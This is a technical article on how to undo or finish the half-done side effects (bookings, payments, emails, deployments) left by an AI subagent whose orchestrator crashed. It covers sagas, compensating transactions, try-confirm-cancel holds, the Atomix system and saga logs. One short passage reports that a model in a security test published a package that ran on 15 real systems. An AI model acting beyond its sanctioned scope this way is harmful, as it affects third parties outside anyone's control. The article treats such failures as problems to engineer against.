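# Undoing or completing the unfinished work of an orphaned AI subagent: sagas and compensating actions

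## What is a saga, and what does an orphaned subagent leave half done?

A saga is a long job split into steps that each take effect immediately. Most steps have a compensating action, which makes up for the step if the rest of the job fails. Database researchers developed the idea in the 1980s. It matters for AI agents because those built on language models now make bookings and payments, send messages and deploy software on people's behalf, and these jobs can stop halfway.

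Several AI agents often share a job. The orchestrator plans the job and hands out its parts, a subagent carries out one of those parts, and the principal is the person or organisation they work for. A side effect is anything an agent's action changes outside the agent, such as a booking, a payment or a deployed program. A subagent is orphaned when the orchestrator crashes, or someone stops it, before the subagent's work or its effects are complete.

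### A workshop at 14:02

Take a company that wants to hold a workshop for its customers. Its orchestrator gives the arrangements to one subagent, which has four things to do, in this order:

| Step | What the subagent does | Terms | State at 14:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | buys a flight | €420; cancelling costs €60 | confirmed |
| T2 | books a hotel | €300; free to cancel until 18:00 | confirmed |
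| T3 | pays the venue a deposit | €500; non-refundable | request timed out |
| T4 | emails the invitations | no recall once sent | none sent |

At 14:02 the orchestrator crashes. The company has booked €720 of travel for a workshop, but nobody has been invited and there may be no venue. The deposit request has an unknown outcome, because the venue may never have received it, or may have taken the €500 and sent a reply that got lost. Cancelling the hotel and flight immediately would lose the company €60 if the venue never received the request, and €560 if it took the deposit. If the company waits until after 18:00, it can no longer cancel the hotel for free. Two steps are done and a third may be, so the principal might well prefer that somebody finish the job rather than undo it.

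Ending the subagent neither undoes nor completes its unfinished work. Jido, a framework for building agents, can be set to respond to a parent agent's death by shutting down the child (the default), letting it continue silently, or letting it continue and sending it a signal that it is now an orphan. These settings only affect the running child, so the hotel booking remains in place under all three unless a developer has written code that cancels it in response to the signal.

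### Why one transaction cannot cover it

Databases have long avoided half-finished work by using transactions, which are groups of actions that either all take effect or have no effect. This property is called atomicity. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced it to contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none. A database usually locks the records a transaction touches until the transaction ends, so that nobody else acts on changes that may still be undone.

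When the records are on several machines, the classic protocol is two-phase commit, described in Gray and Lamport's *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004). A coordinating process asks every participant to prepare. Each participant that can complete its part replies that it is prepared, then waits for the coordinator's decision. If all of them reply, the coordinator tells them all to commit. If any takes too long to reply, it tells them all to abort. If the coordinator fails after every participant has replied, the participants can't tell whether it decided to commit or abort, so they wait until someone repairs it.

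For the workshop, an airline, a hotel and a venue would each hold stock in that suspended state at the request of a customer's software agent. If the coordinator crashed at the wrong moment, all three would be left waiting. Gray and Lamport address this by spreading the decision over 2F+1 coordinators, of which any F may fail. But the airline would still have to join the protocol, and it has little reason to let a stranger lock its seats. Helland (2004), in *Why I hate the phrase “Long Running Transactions”…*, argued more generally that atomicity does not carry across separate services because their dealings are too loosely connected. He preferred to speak of long-running work.

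Gray had already described this difficulty in 1981, with an example much like the workshop. A travel agent negotiates with airlines, car rental companies and hotels, and then the customer cancels the trip. The customer sees the trip as a single transaction, but the airline treats the flight as a separate, completed transaction that the agent can't withdraw from unilaterally. The agent can only reverse it by running another transaction, a cancellation, which Gray called a compensating transaction. Gray described most of what a saga needs when he suggested that each completed step should return the name and parameters of its compensating transaction, and that the parent should keep them in a log.

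### The two permitted histories

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) named this arrangement and proposed it as a way to reduce the delays that long transactions cause. A transaction that runs for hours holds its locks for hours, and other transactions have to wait. Deadlocks are also a problem, since their frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction touches, according to an analysis by Gray that the paper cites. The paper gives the example of a program that reserves seats on several flights and pauses for the customer after each one. The first flight doesn't need to stay locked while the customer thinks about the second. But the reservations belong together, so the system must also guarantee that a crash won't leave only three of five seats reserved.

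A saga, in their definition, is a long transaction that a programmer can break into smaller ones, T1 to Tn. Each is an ordinary transaction that commits on its own, and other people's transactions may run in between. For each Ti the programmer supplies a compensating transaction Ci. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences takes place. Either

T1, T2, …, Tn

or, for some j with 0 ≤ j < n,

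T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

The first is the completed job. The second is backward recovery, which compensates the completed steps in reverse order. With j = 2, the workshop saga would buy the flight, book the hotel, cancel the hotel and then cancel the flight. The guarantee rules out stopping after T1 and T2 without finishing or compensating, which is roughly where the company stands at 14:02. The guarantee needs only n − 1 compensating transactions, because the saga ends when the last step commits and that step never has to be undone. That suits the invitations, which nobody can recall. But a mailing to fifty customers is not a database transaction, and it can stop after the twentieth.

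A compensating action offsets the effect of a step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. If Ti reserves a seat, Ci subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't restore the number from before Ti, because other customers have booked and cancelled since then. The residue is whatever remains after compensation. In the workshop example, cancelling the flight leaves a €60 fee and an entry in the airline's books. Garcia-Molina and Salem extend the idea to a posted letter, which can be followed by a second letter explaining the problem, and a printed cheque, which the bank can be asked to stop. They concede that compensation may not be possible after firing a missile.

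A saga lacks isolation, the protection against seeing other people's unfinished work, so every step is visible as soon as it commits. A curious mind's *Saga Transactions* (2019), a blog post on the 1987 paper, gives a simple example. One customer's order reserves the last item in stock, and a second customer's order aborts because none are left. The first order then fails its credit check and the item goes back into stock, so the shop has lost a sale it could have filled. In the same way, the subagent's hotel booking could cause another guest to be turned away from a room that is later released. Garcia-Molina and Salem give a banking example, in which an early step withdraws money and a later one deposits it elsewhere, so an audit run between the two would show money missing. Their remedy is to record money in transit in its own place in the database. That requires control of the database,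 and the company with the workshop controls neither the airline's nor the hotel's.

An older, less harmful kind of orphan occurs in nested transactions, where a parent transaction starts child transactions. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), a formal account of sagas and related models, describes how a finished child's effects become visible to its parent and siblings but are not yet permanent. A child whose parent has ended is an orphan and will not commit, so it leaves nothing behind. In a saga, however, the steps commit before the saga does, so an orphaned step leaves its effects in place, such as a booked flight.

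### The log, and the two ways out of a failure

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, sagas are run by a part of the database system called the saga execution component. Programs tell it when a saga and each of its steps begin and end, and it logs every such command before acting on it. The most important entry is the one at the end of a step, where the program names the compensating transaction and supplies its parameters. For T2, that would be a program for cancelling hotel bookings and this booking's reference. A saga log is a lasting record of this sort, listing the steps begun, the steps completed and the compensating actions they need. The recovery coordinator is whatever program, agent or person reads the log after a failure and brings the job to an end.

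Suppose T1 and T2 have committed and the program aborts the saga halfway through T3. The component logs the decision to abort, has the database restore the values that T3 had overwritten, looks up C2 and C1, runs them in that order and writes a closing log entry. The log also records the compensating transactions, so that after a second crash, while they are still running, the system can determine what work remains.

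The other way out is forward recovery, which carries the remaining steps through to the end. It depends on save-points, stored copies of the running program's state to which the system can return. Garcia-Molina and Salem give this history as an example:

T1, T2, C2, T2, T3, T4, T5, C5, C4, T4, T5, T6.

The system crashed after T2, compensated T2, returned to the save-point after T1 and ran T2 again. It failed a second time after T5 and had to go back only as far as T3. This kind of recovery combines both directions, since the system goes back a short way and then continues forward to the end.

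Compensating transactions become unnecessary if the system takes a save-point before every step and programs are not allowed to abort a saga themselves. After a crash, the system rolls back the interrupted step, retries it and carries on. This assumes that every step will succeed if retried often enough, which is more or less true of computing interest on bank accounts. It isn't true of the venue deposit, because the hall may have gone to someone else. If the first request did go through, a retry can also cost a second €500.

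### What the 1987 paper takes for granted about a crash

In *Sagas*, the database recovers from a crash by first committing or aborting every pending transaction. The saga execution component then checks the log for each saga. A saga with both a beginning and an end in the log is complete. If the end is missing, the component finds the last committed step that has not been compensated and works backwards from there. No step is in doubt by this time, because the steps and the log are in the same system. The deposit of 14:02 doesn't fit this scheme, because nobody on the company's side can tell whether it was committed or aborted. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error from a web service does not by itself prove that nothing happened. Keeping a careful record of one's own request does not help if the receiver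 kept no record that could be used to detect a duplicate.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also assume that both the log and the code survive. They keep two copies of the log to protect it. An ordinary database can repair itself from the old values in its log without any application program, but undoing a saga requires running compensating transactions such as C2, so their code must still exist. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having the saga's first transaction store the code for all later transactions, including the compensating ones, in the database.

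For databases that do not support sagas, the paper proposes a separate process called the saga daemon, which is always active and is restarted by the operating system after a crash. It scans the tables for pending sagas and issues whatever compensating or ordinary transactions they still need. It can also scan at intervals to catch sagas whose program died while the database kept running. The daemon can therefore complete or undo a saga even if the program that started it never restarts.

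The paper's parallel saga resembles an orchestrator with subagents. A parent process starts child processes, and the execution component records which process started which. Backward recovery then compensates a child's steps before any steps the parent took before starting that child. Forward recovery is harder because if the parent has to restart from a point before it created the child, the child's save-point is useless, however far the child had got. A subagent's saved progress may be useless for the same reason if its orchestrator restarts from before it delegated the workshop, since the new plan may call for a different city. The 1987 model allows only two levels, the saga and its simple transactions. *Modeling Long-Running Activities as Nested Sagas* (Garcia-Molina, Gawlick and colleagues, 1991) later covered sagas within sagas, which are closer to the way agents delegate.

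### From one database to agents that plan

Sagas began as a way to improve performance inside a single database, according to *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*. Their main use came later, when companies split large applications into microservices, small services that each keep their own database behind an interface. An order that touched inventory, payment and shipping could no longer run as one transaction in a shared database, so it became a saga. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) names AWS Step Functions and Camunda among the workflow engines that support the pattern natively. Temporal's *Saga Pattern* shows it in a durable execution engine, software that records a program's progress so that another machine can resume it after a crash. The pattern is newer in work on agents. *Agent libOS* (2026) traces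 its development from the original sagas to SagaLLM, which applies them to planning by language models, and to the system presented in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026). *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

Two things change when agents do the job. The first is that the plan is made at run time. In Temporal's example, a developer writes the step that adds a client record and, next to it, the compensation that removes the record, long before there are any customers. Nobody wrote T2 and C2 for the workshop in advance. The subagent found the hotel and its 18:00 deadline while it was running.

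Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, analysed 147 recorded incidents on a platform whose agents write and repair software. Because an agent there generates its operations as it goes, developers have no place in the code to attach an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. Developers had worked out keys in advance for the platform's own recovery actions, and deduplication worked for those. The harm occurred in a class of action that nobody had listed. A log of published events, kept outside the area that the platform cleans between runs, collected 21 events over six runs of the same task. A test that expected exactly one event found three, some of them from earlier runs, so the component could not pass even if its code was correct. The incidents come from one platform and were diagnosed by the people who run it, so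 the counts are weak evidence about other systems. However, any agent that generates its steps as it goes will lack a place in the code for a developer to attach a key.

Forward recovery also works less well with agents. Returning to a save-point makes sense if the program then does what it would have done before. Shaikh and colleagues found that replaying an agent restores its position in the job but not its behaviour, so their platform sets such work aside instead of retrying it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) likewise explains more generally that a language model produces a different output when it runs a task again, and that its calls to outside services may repeat effects that have already happened. A restarted subagent could book a different hotel, leaving the company to pay for both.

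The other change is that the planner may never come back. Garcia-Molina and Salem's daemon could work without the program that began the saga, because the log and the stored code held everything it needed. An orchestrator keeps much of its plan in its context, the text the model works from, and a crash can erase that text. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that the real value of a subagent lies in what it keeps out of that context. This is probably good advice while the orchestrator is running, but it also splits the information between the two agents. The workshop's subagent has the booking references and the hotel's deadline, while the orchestrator's context held the purpose of the workshop and what else depended on the date. Restarting the orchestrator does not restore that context unless somebody saved it, and if a person stopped the orchestrator on purpose, a restart may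 be what that person wanted to prevent.

Current software handles the gap in different ways. The agent runtime described in OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* resumes interrupted subagents after its central process restarts, provided it can restore the authority of the person who started them. Jido does not reconnect children when their parent restarts. A new coordinator has to explicitly adopt each child, and until then, the function the child uses to report to its parent returns nothing.

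## Which actions can be undone, and which should wait or expire instead?

Whoever takes over the workshop after 14:02 needs to know which of its effects can still be reversed and what reversing them would cost. Part of the answer comes from database theory, and much of the rest comes from the terms that airlines, hotels and payment companies set. A good deal also depends on how the subagent arranged its actions. For example, nobody has to cancel a reservation that expires by itself or apologise for an email that is still waiting to be sent.

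### Restoring an earlier state and compensating

Writing back the old values from a log undoes a transaction exactly, but only if no other transaction has used the new ones. If a second transaction has read them, the database must abort it too, along with any transaction that read its results. Database researchers call this a cascading abort. Locks prevent it within an ordinary transaction, but a saga releases its locks after every step.

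In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) say that a compensating transaction should remove the effects of an earlier transaction, T, but leave alone the work of T's dependents, the transactions that read what T wrote. The database must be consistent afterwards, but it may differ from the one that would have existed without T. Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock from its supplier and to put the customer on a mailing list. Shop policy determines whether the customer gets a refund or store credit, whether the order to the supplier stands and whether the customer stays on the list, so a log of old values is not enough to work out how to compensate for the sale.

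Korth and colleagues set a few rules for every compensating transaction. It must exactly undo the original transaction's changes to any value that no other transaction has touched in the meantime. Other transactions may see the database before or after the compensation, but never partway through. Once the compensation begins, it must finish, even if the system crashes.

### What makes a compensation sound

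To judge a compensation, Korth and colleagues compare two histories that start from the same state S. History X contains T, its dependents and the compensating transaction CT. History Y contains only the dependents, as though T had never happened. If X(S) is the state in which X ends, then X is sound when there is some such Y for which

X(S) = Y(S).

They show that X is sound if each operation of the dependents commutes with each operation of CT, meaning that their order makes no difference. One can then move CT back through the history until it directly follows T, where the two cancel out.

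Suppose a = 10 and b = 5. Transaction T adds 2 to a, making it 12. A dependent transaction then adds b to a, making it 17. The compensating transaction CT subtracts 2, leaving 15. The compensation is sound because the dependent transaction would also have produced 15 if T had never run. If CT had instead restored a to 10, it would have erased the dependent transaction's work.

The condition fails as soon as a dependent makes a decision based on what T did. Suppose a plane has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. T reserves the last five seats. A dependent then requests three and is rejected because the plane is full. CT cancels T's reservations, leaving 95 reservations and 11 rejections. Without T, there would have been 98 reservations and 10 rejections. This history isn't sound, but Korth and colleagues consider it acceptable, and most airlines would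 presumably agree.

They therefore define weaker versions, in which the two end states only have to be related in some chosen way. One useful relation requires every rule that holds at the end of Y to hold at the end of X too. If the rule for the plane is that reservations never exceed seats, the compensation passes because the rule holds in both histories.

The company with the workshop could not check even this much, because the dependents of its hotel booking are other guests, perhaps one whom the hotel turned away at 13:00, and only the hotel can see them. The company can still choose its own compensating actions well. Suppose the subagent also blocked out the date in a shared calendar, and a colleague has since added a meeting on another day. Deleting the subagent's entry commutes with adding the colleague's, so the meeting stays, whereas restoring yesterday's copy of the calendar would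 delete it. Each time an agent recovers by restoring a snapshot of shared data, it risks erasing other people's changes.

Korth and colleagues' theory leaves out what Gray called real actions, such as dispensing money, because no later operation inverts them. The field also did not settle on their definition of compensation. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a later survey, describes many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory.

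### Six kinds of action

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls when the effects of an agent's tool calls become final. It classifies effects by whether compensation can undo them and whether the software can postpone them. A database write is reversible, a refundable purchase is reversible at a cost, and an email is irreversible. The table applies these classes to six kinds of agent action.

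| Action | Class | Inverse | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database change | reversible | make the opposite change | log entries; decisions that others based on the value |
| Booking | reversible, often at a cost | cancel | a fee; a customer turned away in the meantime |
| Payment | reversible at a cost, if the payee agrees | refund | processing and currency conversion fees |
| Deployment | reversible at a cost | put the previous version back | whatever the new version did while it ran |
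| Message | irreversible | none; a correction can follow | what the recipient has read |
| Published file | irreversible after the first download | none; removal stops further downloads | copies on other people's machines |

An action's class can change with time. The workshop's hotel booking is free to cancel at 17:59 but may not be at 18:01. Similarly, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can cancel a payment at no cost before it completes. Afterwards the business has to issue a refund, and Stripe keeps the original processing fee. Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments* adds that the business doesn't get its currency conversion fees back either. If the business's Stripe balance is too low, a card refund stays pending until there is enough money, and refunds to other payment methods fail.

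Only the payee can issue these refunds. An agent that charges customers for a shop can reverse the charge itself, but the workshop's subagent acts for the payer and can only ask the venue, whose terms rule out a refund. The €500 deposit is irreversible because of a contract, even though the money could technically be sent back. Mohammadi and colleagues also put payments in more than one class. They count refundable purchases as reversible at a cost and transfers as irreversible, so somebody has to read the terms before classifying a payment.

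After a deployment, the previous version of the program is usually still available, but restoring it doesn't undo any orders the new version took or notifications it sent. If the new version converted stored records to a new format, the old one may be unable to read them, and restoring it then makes matters worse. An agent that deploys software therefore needs two compensating actions, one for the program and one for the data.

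Messages and published files are hard to undo because their effects are outside the sender's control. In a 2026 security test, one of Anthropic's models published a package that ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before the registry removed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Some actions can't be classified until someone examines them individually. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote adapters, small pieces of code that stand between an agent and a tool, for several kinds of work. The file adapter can restore a file's previous contents or delete a new file. The web browsing adapter understandably has no general compensating action, since one click may sort a list of hotels and the next may book a room. A booking that an agent makes through a website is therefore harder to undo than one made through a booking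 service's programming interface, where cancelling is a named operation.

### Reservations that expire

An orphaned subagent's job may have nobody left to cancel it. Try-confirm-cancel is a design in which doing nothing has the same effect as cancelling. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) describes a version for ordinary web services.

In the try phase, the client asks each provider for a reservation. The provider sets the seat or room aside and returns a link to the reservation and its expiry time. If every provider agrees, the client sends a confirmation to each link and the reservations become final. If one provider has nothing available, the client can send cancellations to the others, but it doesn't have to, because each provider cancels the reservation itself when the time is up.

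An explicit cancellation therefore only lets the provider resell the room sooner. Pardon and Pautasso don't require providers to support it, and they let the client ignore any error in reply. In a saga, by contrast, the company still has a €300 booking if the cancellation fails.

The workshop's hotel booking stands unless somebody cancels it. If the hotel had instead agreed to hold the room until 18:00 and nobody did anything, it would put the room back on sale at 18:00 and the company would owe nothing. Both arrangements give the company until 18:00 to decide, but only the hold protects it if the orchestrator never comes back. A hold stops the hotel from selling the room to anyone else for several hours, so the hotel may want a fee for a long one.

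Similarly, a business can authorise a card payment, which reserves the money on the customer's card, and capture it later. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives the example of hotels that authorise the full price before a guest arrives and capture it at check-out. If the authorisation expires before the business captures the money, the customer can spend it again and the payment's status changes to cancelled.

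Suppose the venue had authorised the €500 deposit at 14:01 and planned to capture it when the company confirmed. After the crash no confirmation arrives, so the venue captures nothing and the hold expires after seven days, Stripe's usual period for an online card payment. The company loses no money, though it can't spend that €500 for a week. The lost reply would also matter less, because the hold expires even if the subagent never heard about it.

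These deadlines are less exact than the hotel's 18:00. Stripe's five-day window for online Visa payments that the merchant initiates is actually four days and 18 hours. Mollie's *Place a hold for a payment* lists 30 days for Mastercard, where Stripe's standard window is seven. Airwallex's *Place a hold on a payment method* warns that some card issuers end an authorisation before or after the official date. Releasing a hold early may not work either, because Mollie can only pass on the request and the issuing bank decides. Some payment methods, including the bank payment systems ACH and iDEAL, don't offer separate authorisation and capture through Stripe. A recovery coordinator should therefore confirm well before the stated deadline and shouldn't rely on the money being back on a particular day.

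### A crash between two confirmations

Expiry protects the company completely only until the first confirmation. For example, if the airline and the hotel are both holding reservations until 18:00 and the orchestrator sends the confirmations itself, starting with the flight's, that full protection ends once the flight is confirmed.

| When the orchestrator crashes | If it is back before 18:00 | If it is not |
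|---|---|---|
| before either confirmation | it can still confirm both or cancel both | both holds lapse and the company owes nothing |
| after the flight, before the hotel | it confirms the hotel, and both bookings are final | the company has a flight and no room |
| after both | both bookings are final | both bookings are final |

In the middle row, a restarted orchestrator may not know whether the airline received its confirmation. It can send the confirmation again, because Pardon and Pautasso require confirmations to be idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. If the orchestrator returns after 18:00, the hotel answers that the reservation no longer exists. The flight is now an ordinary purchase, so the company is left with a saga that has one completed step. It has to cancel the flight for €60 or find a room elsewhere.

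Pardon and Pautasso reduce the risk by moving the confirmations to a separate coordinator. The orchestrator, as the client, sends it all the links and expiry times in one request. The coordinator logs the links it is working on so that it can continue with the remaining ones after a crash. It can also decline to start if one of the holds is about to expire. Once the orchestrator has handed over the list, its crash no longer endangers the job, and if it crashes earlier, it leaves only holds, which expire.

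The coordinator can still fail before it has confirmed every hold, or lose contact with one provider until that provider's hold expires. Pardon and Pautasso distinguish two kinds of failure that the coordinator reports to the client. If every hold expired before the coordinator could confirm any, it reports that the whole job failed, and nothing is left inconsistent. If some providers confirmed and others didn't, it reports a conflict and can list which links went through, and a person has to resolve it.

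A crash during two-phase commit, by contrast, can block the airline's seats but can't leave the trip half booked. With try-confirm-cancel, the airline never waits past its own deadline, but half the trip may be gone if the confirmation is late. Businesses that sell perishable things such as hotel nights are much more likely to accept try-confirm-cancel, because they already understand time limits on reservations. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes support for the design in a commercial product, but the design still requires the seller's cooperation, since a developer can't add a hold to an airline that doesn't offer one.

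### Holding an email back until the rest is settled

An ordinary mail server doesn't support reservations, so only software on the agent's side can keep an email from being sent too early. The workshop's plan does this by putting the invitations last. Ordering becomes harder when several agents work on the same bookings, or when an agent tries two plans at once and drops one. Atomix handles these cases by placing a gate in front of every irreversible call.

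Its unit is a transaction, a group of reads and effects that should succeed or fail together. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend making each transaction one phase of an agent's work, larger than a single call and smaller than a long job. If the four workshop steps formed one transaction, it would run as follows.

Atomix passes each call through an adapter, which records the resources that the call reads or changes and the class of its effect. The flight and the hotel are reversible at a cost, so Atomix makes those calls at once and stores the cancellation for each. It holds back the deposit and the invitations, and tells the subagent only that they are queued. It stores changes that it can keep private, such as edits to a local file, and applies them later.

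When every call has returned, been queued or been stopped, the orchestrator seals the transaction. Sealing bars any further reads or effects. If one arrives anyway, Atomix aborts the whole transaction.

**The commit test.** Every transaction carries a number, its epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work. Every resource has a frontier, a number that only goes up. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to e once every transaction with an epoch below e that touches the resource has finished. A sealed transaction T may commit only if

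frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed,

where e(T) is the highest epoch among T's recorded reads and effects. Say the workshop has epoch 9, and another of the company's agents, with epoch 7, is still changing the same hotel booking. The booking's frontier can't pass 7 until that agent has finished, so the workshop waits and its invitations stay in the queue. Once the other agent is done, the frontier moves to 9 and the test succeeds.

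Atomix then checks whether anything the subagent read has changed since. If the other agent moved the booking to a different night, the invitations may contain the wrong date, so Atomix aborts the transaction and tries again with the new information. A developer can also have the content checked at this point. If the checks pass, Atomix accepts the flight and hotel as final and releases the deposit and the invitations.

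Atomix aborts if a call fails, a check blocks the commit or the orchestrator chooses another plan. It discards everything in the queue, then runs the stored compensations in reverse order of dependency, cancelling the hotel and the flight. It labels each outcome so that an operator can see what is left. A successful cancellation is clean, while a €60 fee or a failed cancellation is unresolved.

Queuing has two weaknesses in the workshop example. First, the subagent gets no receipt for a queued call, so it can't put the venue's booking number into the invitations if the deposit is waiting in the same queue. It would have to split the job in two and pay the deposit before writing to anyone. Second, when a transaction has more than one irreversible action, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the deposit can go through and the mail server can then reject the invitations. Atomix retries,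 stops and records a partial commit. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the level of the tools can prevent this, because the bank and the mail server would have to commit together.

### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model uses software tools to handle customers' orders. They made individual tool calls fail at random, some before the action and others after it had taken effect but before the reply arrived. They counted a task as a clean success if the model completed it and left no duplicates or other residue. Each figure comes from 30 tasks.

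A separate test covered 500 cases in which an email should not go out because the job it belonged to had failed or changed. A real mail or web endpoint recorded what got through.

| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls failing | Clean success, 30% failing | Wrong emails released, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
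| Saga compensation | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Three other methods scored between 3% and 7% at the higher fault rate. Checkpoint replay, which reruns the workflow from a saved state, did about as well as Atomix. They differed by one task, 17 against 16, and in a larger comparison at the lower fault rate, with 114 runs each, the difference could still have been due to chance. Replay did much worse with the emails, because rerunning a step can resend its email.

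The low figure for sagas needs careful interpretation because the measure counts completed tasks, so a saga that undoes everything perfectly scores no better than one that leaves a mess. For the company, a clean cancellation at 14:10 might be a good result. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote all the competing methods themselves, inside their own test program, rather than running the commercial products that use them.

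The gap also depends a lot on the type of failure. When the only fault was a lost reply after a completed action, Atomix reached 63%, sagas 43% and no protection 30%. When the only fault was a duplicate delivery, no protection reached 73% and Atomix 67%. When faults came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix reached 67% and no protection 60%. Each figure is based on 30 tasks, so differences of six or seven points mean little. Real outages often come in bursts, so the burst test may be a better guide to ordinary use than the more dramatic results at a 30% fault rate.

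The result for emails is firmer. Atomix released none of the emails that should have been held back and delivered all 500 that should have gone out. Sagas failed in four of the five situations tested because they send first and compensate later, and a sent email can't be undone. Try-confirm-cancel and a method based on locks and a log also released none of the emails that should have been held back, once their code covered the email tool. Atomix's advantage over these two is convenience, since it needs about 17 lines of code for each tool, compared with roughly 50 and 30 respectively.

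Try-confirm-cancel also caught up with Atomix in a simulation that combined faults, emails and four agents competing over two orders. With 30% faults, 63% of its runs were clean, against 65% for Atomix and 24% for sagas. It scored only 3% in another test, so it is hard to rank, and the choice between it and Atomix probably depends more on whether providers offer holds than on these results.

All of this depends on someone labelling the actions correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email, Atomix released 300 of the 500 wrong messages. In another test, leaving out the compensating actions left effects behind in 35 of 200 trials. Atomix also doesn't check content on its own, so it would release an invitation with the wrong city in it on schedule. It committed all 22 of the invalid transactions they tried, but none after they added their own check.

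The prototype also has a limit that matters especially for orphaned subagents, because it is a single Python process and its transaction manager runs inside the orchestrator's program. Mohammadi and colleagues killed the process at four points, 50 times each, and found no duplicated effects, but these were small tests on one machine with one kind of database. They make no claim about crashes in a system spread over several machines. If the workshop's orchestrator crashed at 14:02, Atomix would crash too. The deposit and the invitations would stay unsent, as the gate is designed to ensure, but the flight and the hotel would stay booked until someone found the stored cancellations and ran them.

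## What must be written down before the orchestrator is gone?

Stored cancellations for the flight and the hotel are useless if the only copy was in the program that crashed. Whoever takes over the workshop at 14:10 needs a saga log that survived the crash, with enough detail to work out what the subagent did, what it may have done, and how to reverse it.

### Why the context window is not a log

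An agent's context records its plan, its tool calls and the replies, but a crash can erase that record. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's first design for its hosted agents kept each session's record in the same container as the program that called the model, so if the container failed, the session was lost.

Software also shortens the context as a job goes on. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that starts removing the oldest tool results once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). By default it keeps the three most recent results and replaces each older one with a placeholder, but leaves the calls themselves visible. Late in a long job, the context might therefore still show the request to the airline for a flight, but not the booking reference needed to cancel it. Developers can exempt particular tools, and the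 application that sends the prompts still has the full history. However, that application is often the orchestrator, so the history can be lost when the orchestrator crashes.

Compaction goes further, replacing the conversation with a summary that the model writes. In Anthropic's developer kit, if a tool call is pending when compaction starts, the software deletes the call before the model writes the summary. The model then issues the call again if it still seems necessary. Repeating a call is harmless when the tool only reads a file, but repeating the venue deposit is safe only if the first request never went out. Anthropic describes this feature as less suitable for jobs that depend on exact state.

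Even a complete context mixes intentions with facts. It may contain a plan to book the hotel, a remark that the hotel is booked and a summary that lists the venue as settled, but the model wrote all three, and only the hotel's reply is evidence of a booking. A saga log separates intentions from facts because software writes one entry before sending the request and another when the reply arrives.

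### A record for the flight

The table shows a usable record for T1, with details added to the example where necessary.

| Field | Entry for the flight | When the software writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Job and step | workshop-31, T1 | before sending |
| Request as sent | one return ticket, with flight numbers, dates, passenger and the price of €420 | before sending |
| Idempotency key | workshop-31-T1 | before sending |
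| Compensating action and its inputs | cancel any booking made under workshop-31-T1 and accept a €60 fee | before sending |
| Dependencies | T2, because the hotel nights match the flight times | when T2 is planned |
| Deadline | cancel by the day before departure | before sending, corrected from the receipt |
| Owner | the travel subagent, acting for the company's events manager | before sending |
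| Provider's receipt | booking QX7F2M, €420 charged | when the reply arrives |

The log needs the exact request because an agent may word it differently the second time. It also needs the key, because if a successor makes up a new one, the airline will treat the repeated request as a new order and sell the company a second ticket.

Storing whole requests can expose passport numbers and card details. *Agent libOS*, a runtime for language-model agents, keeps readable payloads only if the operator opts in. By default, its reports on a job contain identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data). A successor can use a hash to check whether two requests match, but can't rebuild a lost request from it. The runtime won't continue a job automatically if a payload it needs is missing. Temporal recommends storing references to large data instead of the data itself, partly because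 its engine limits payloads to 2 MB. A flight request is small, but its sensitive parts can still stay in a protected store that the log points to.

An empty compensation field could mean that a step is harmless, that it can't be undone, or that it had no side effects. Temporal's *Distributed Transaction Patterns* advises developers to define a compensation for every step with an external effect, but Temporal's saga example deliberately gives none for creating a customer account, because an empty account does no harm. In the framework described in Microsoft's *Saga Orchestration*, a completed step with no undo address counts as a failed compensation, and the saga goes to a person. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* avoids some of this confusion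 by requiring the decision that permits an action to state its compensation. The invitations should also have an entry, stating that nobody can recall them.

Microsoft's record is close to the one in the table. For each step, it holds an identifier, the agent responsible, separate addresses for carrying out and undoing the step, a time limit and a number of retries. The framework stores the result when the step succeeds. The call that adds a step has no parameter for an idempotency key, so a developer who allows retries on the deposit would have to put a key in the request to avoid a second €500 payment.

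### Where a single step can crash

To buy the flight, the subagent's software logs the intent, sends the request, receives a reply after the airline has committed the booking, and logs that reply. A crash can happen between any two of these steps.

| Crash | What the log contains for T1 | Is there a booking? | What a successor can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| before logging the intent | nothing | no | the request never went out |
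| after logging, before sending | the intent | no | there may be a booking |
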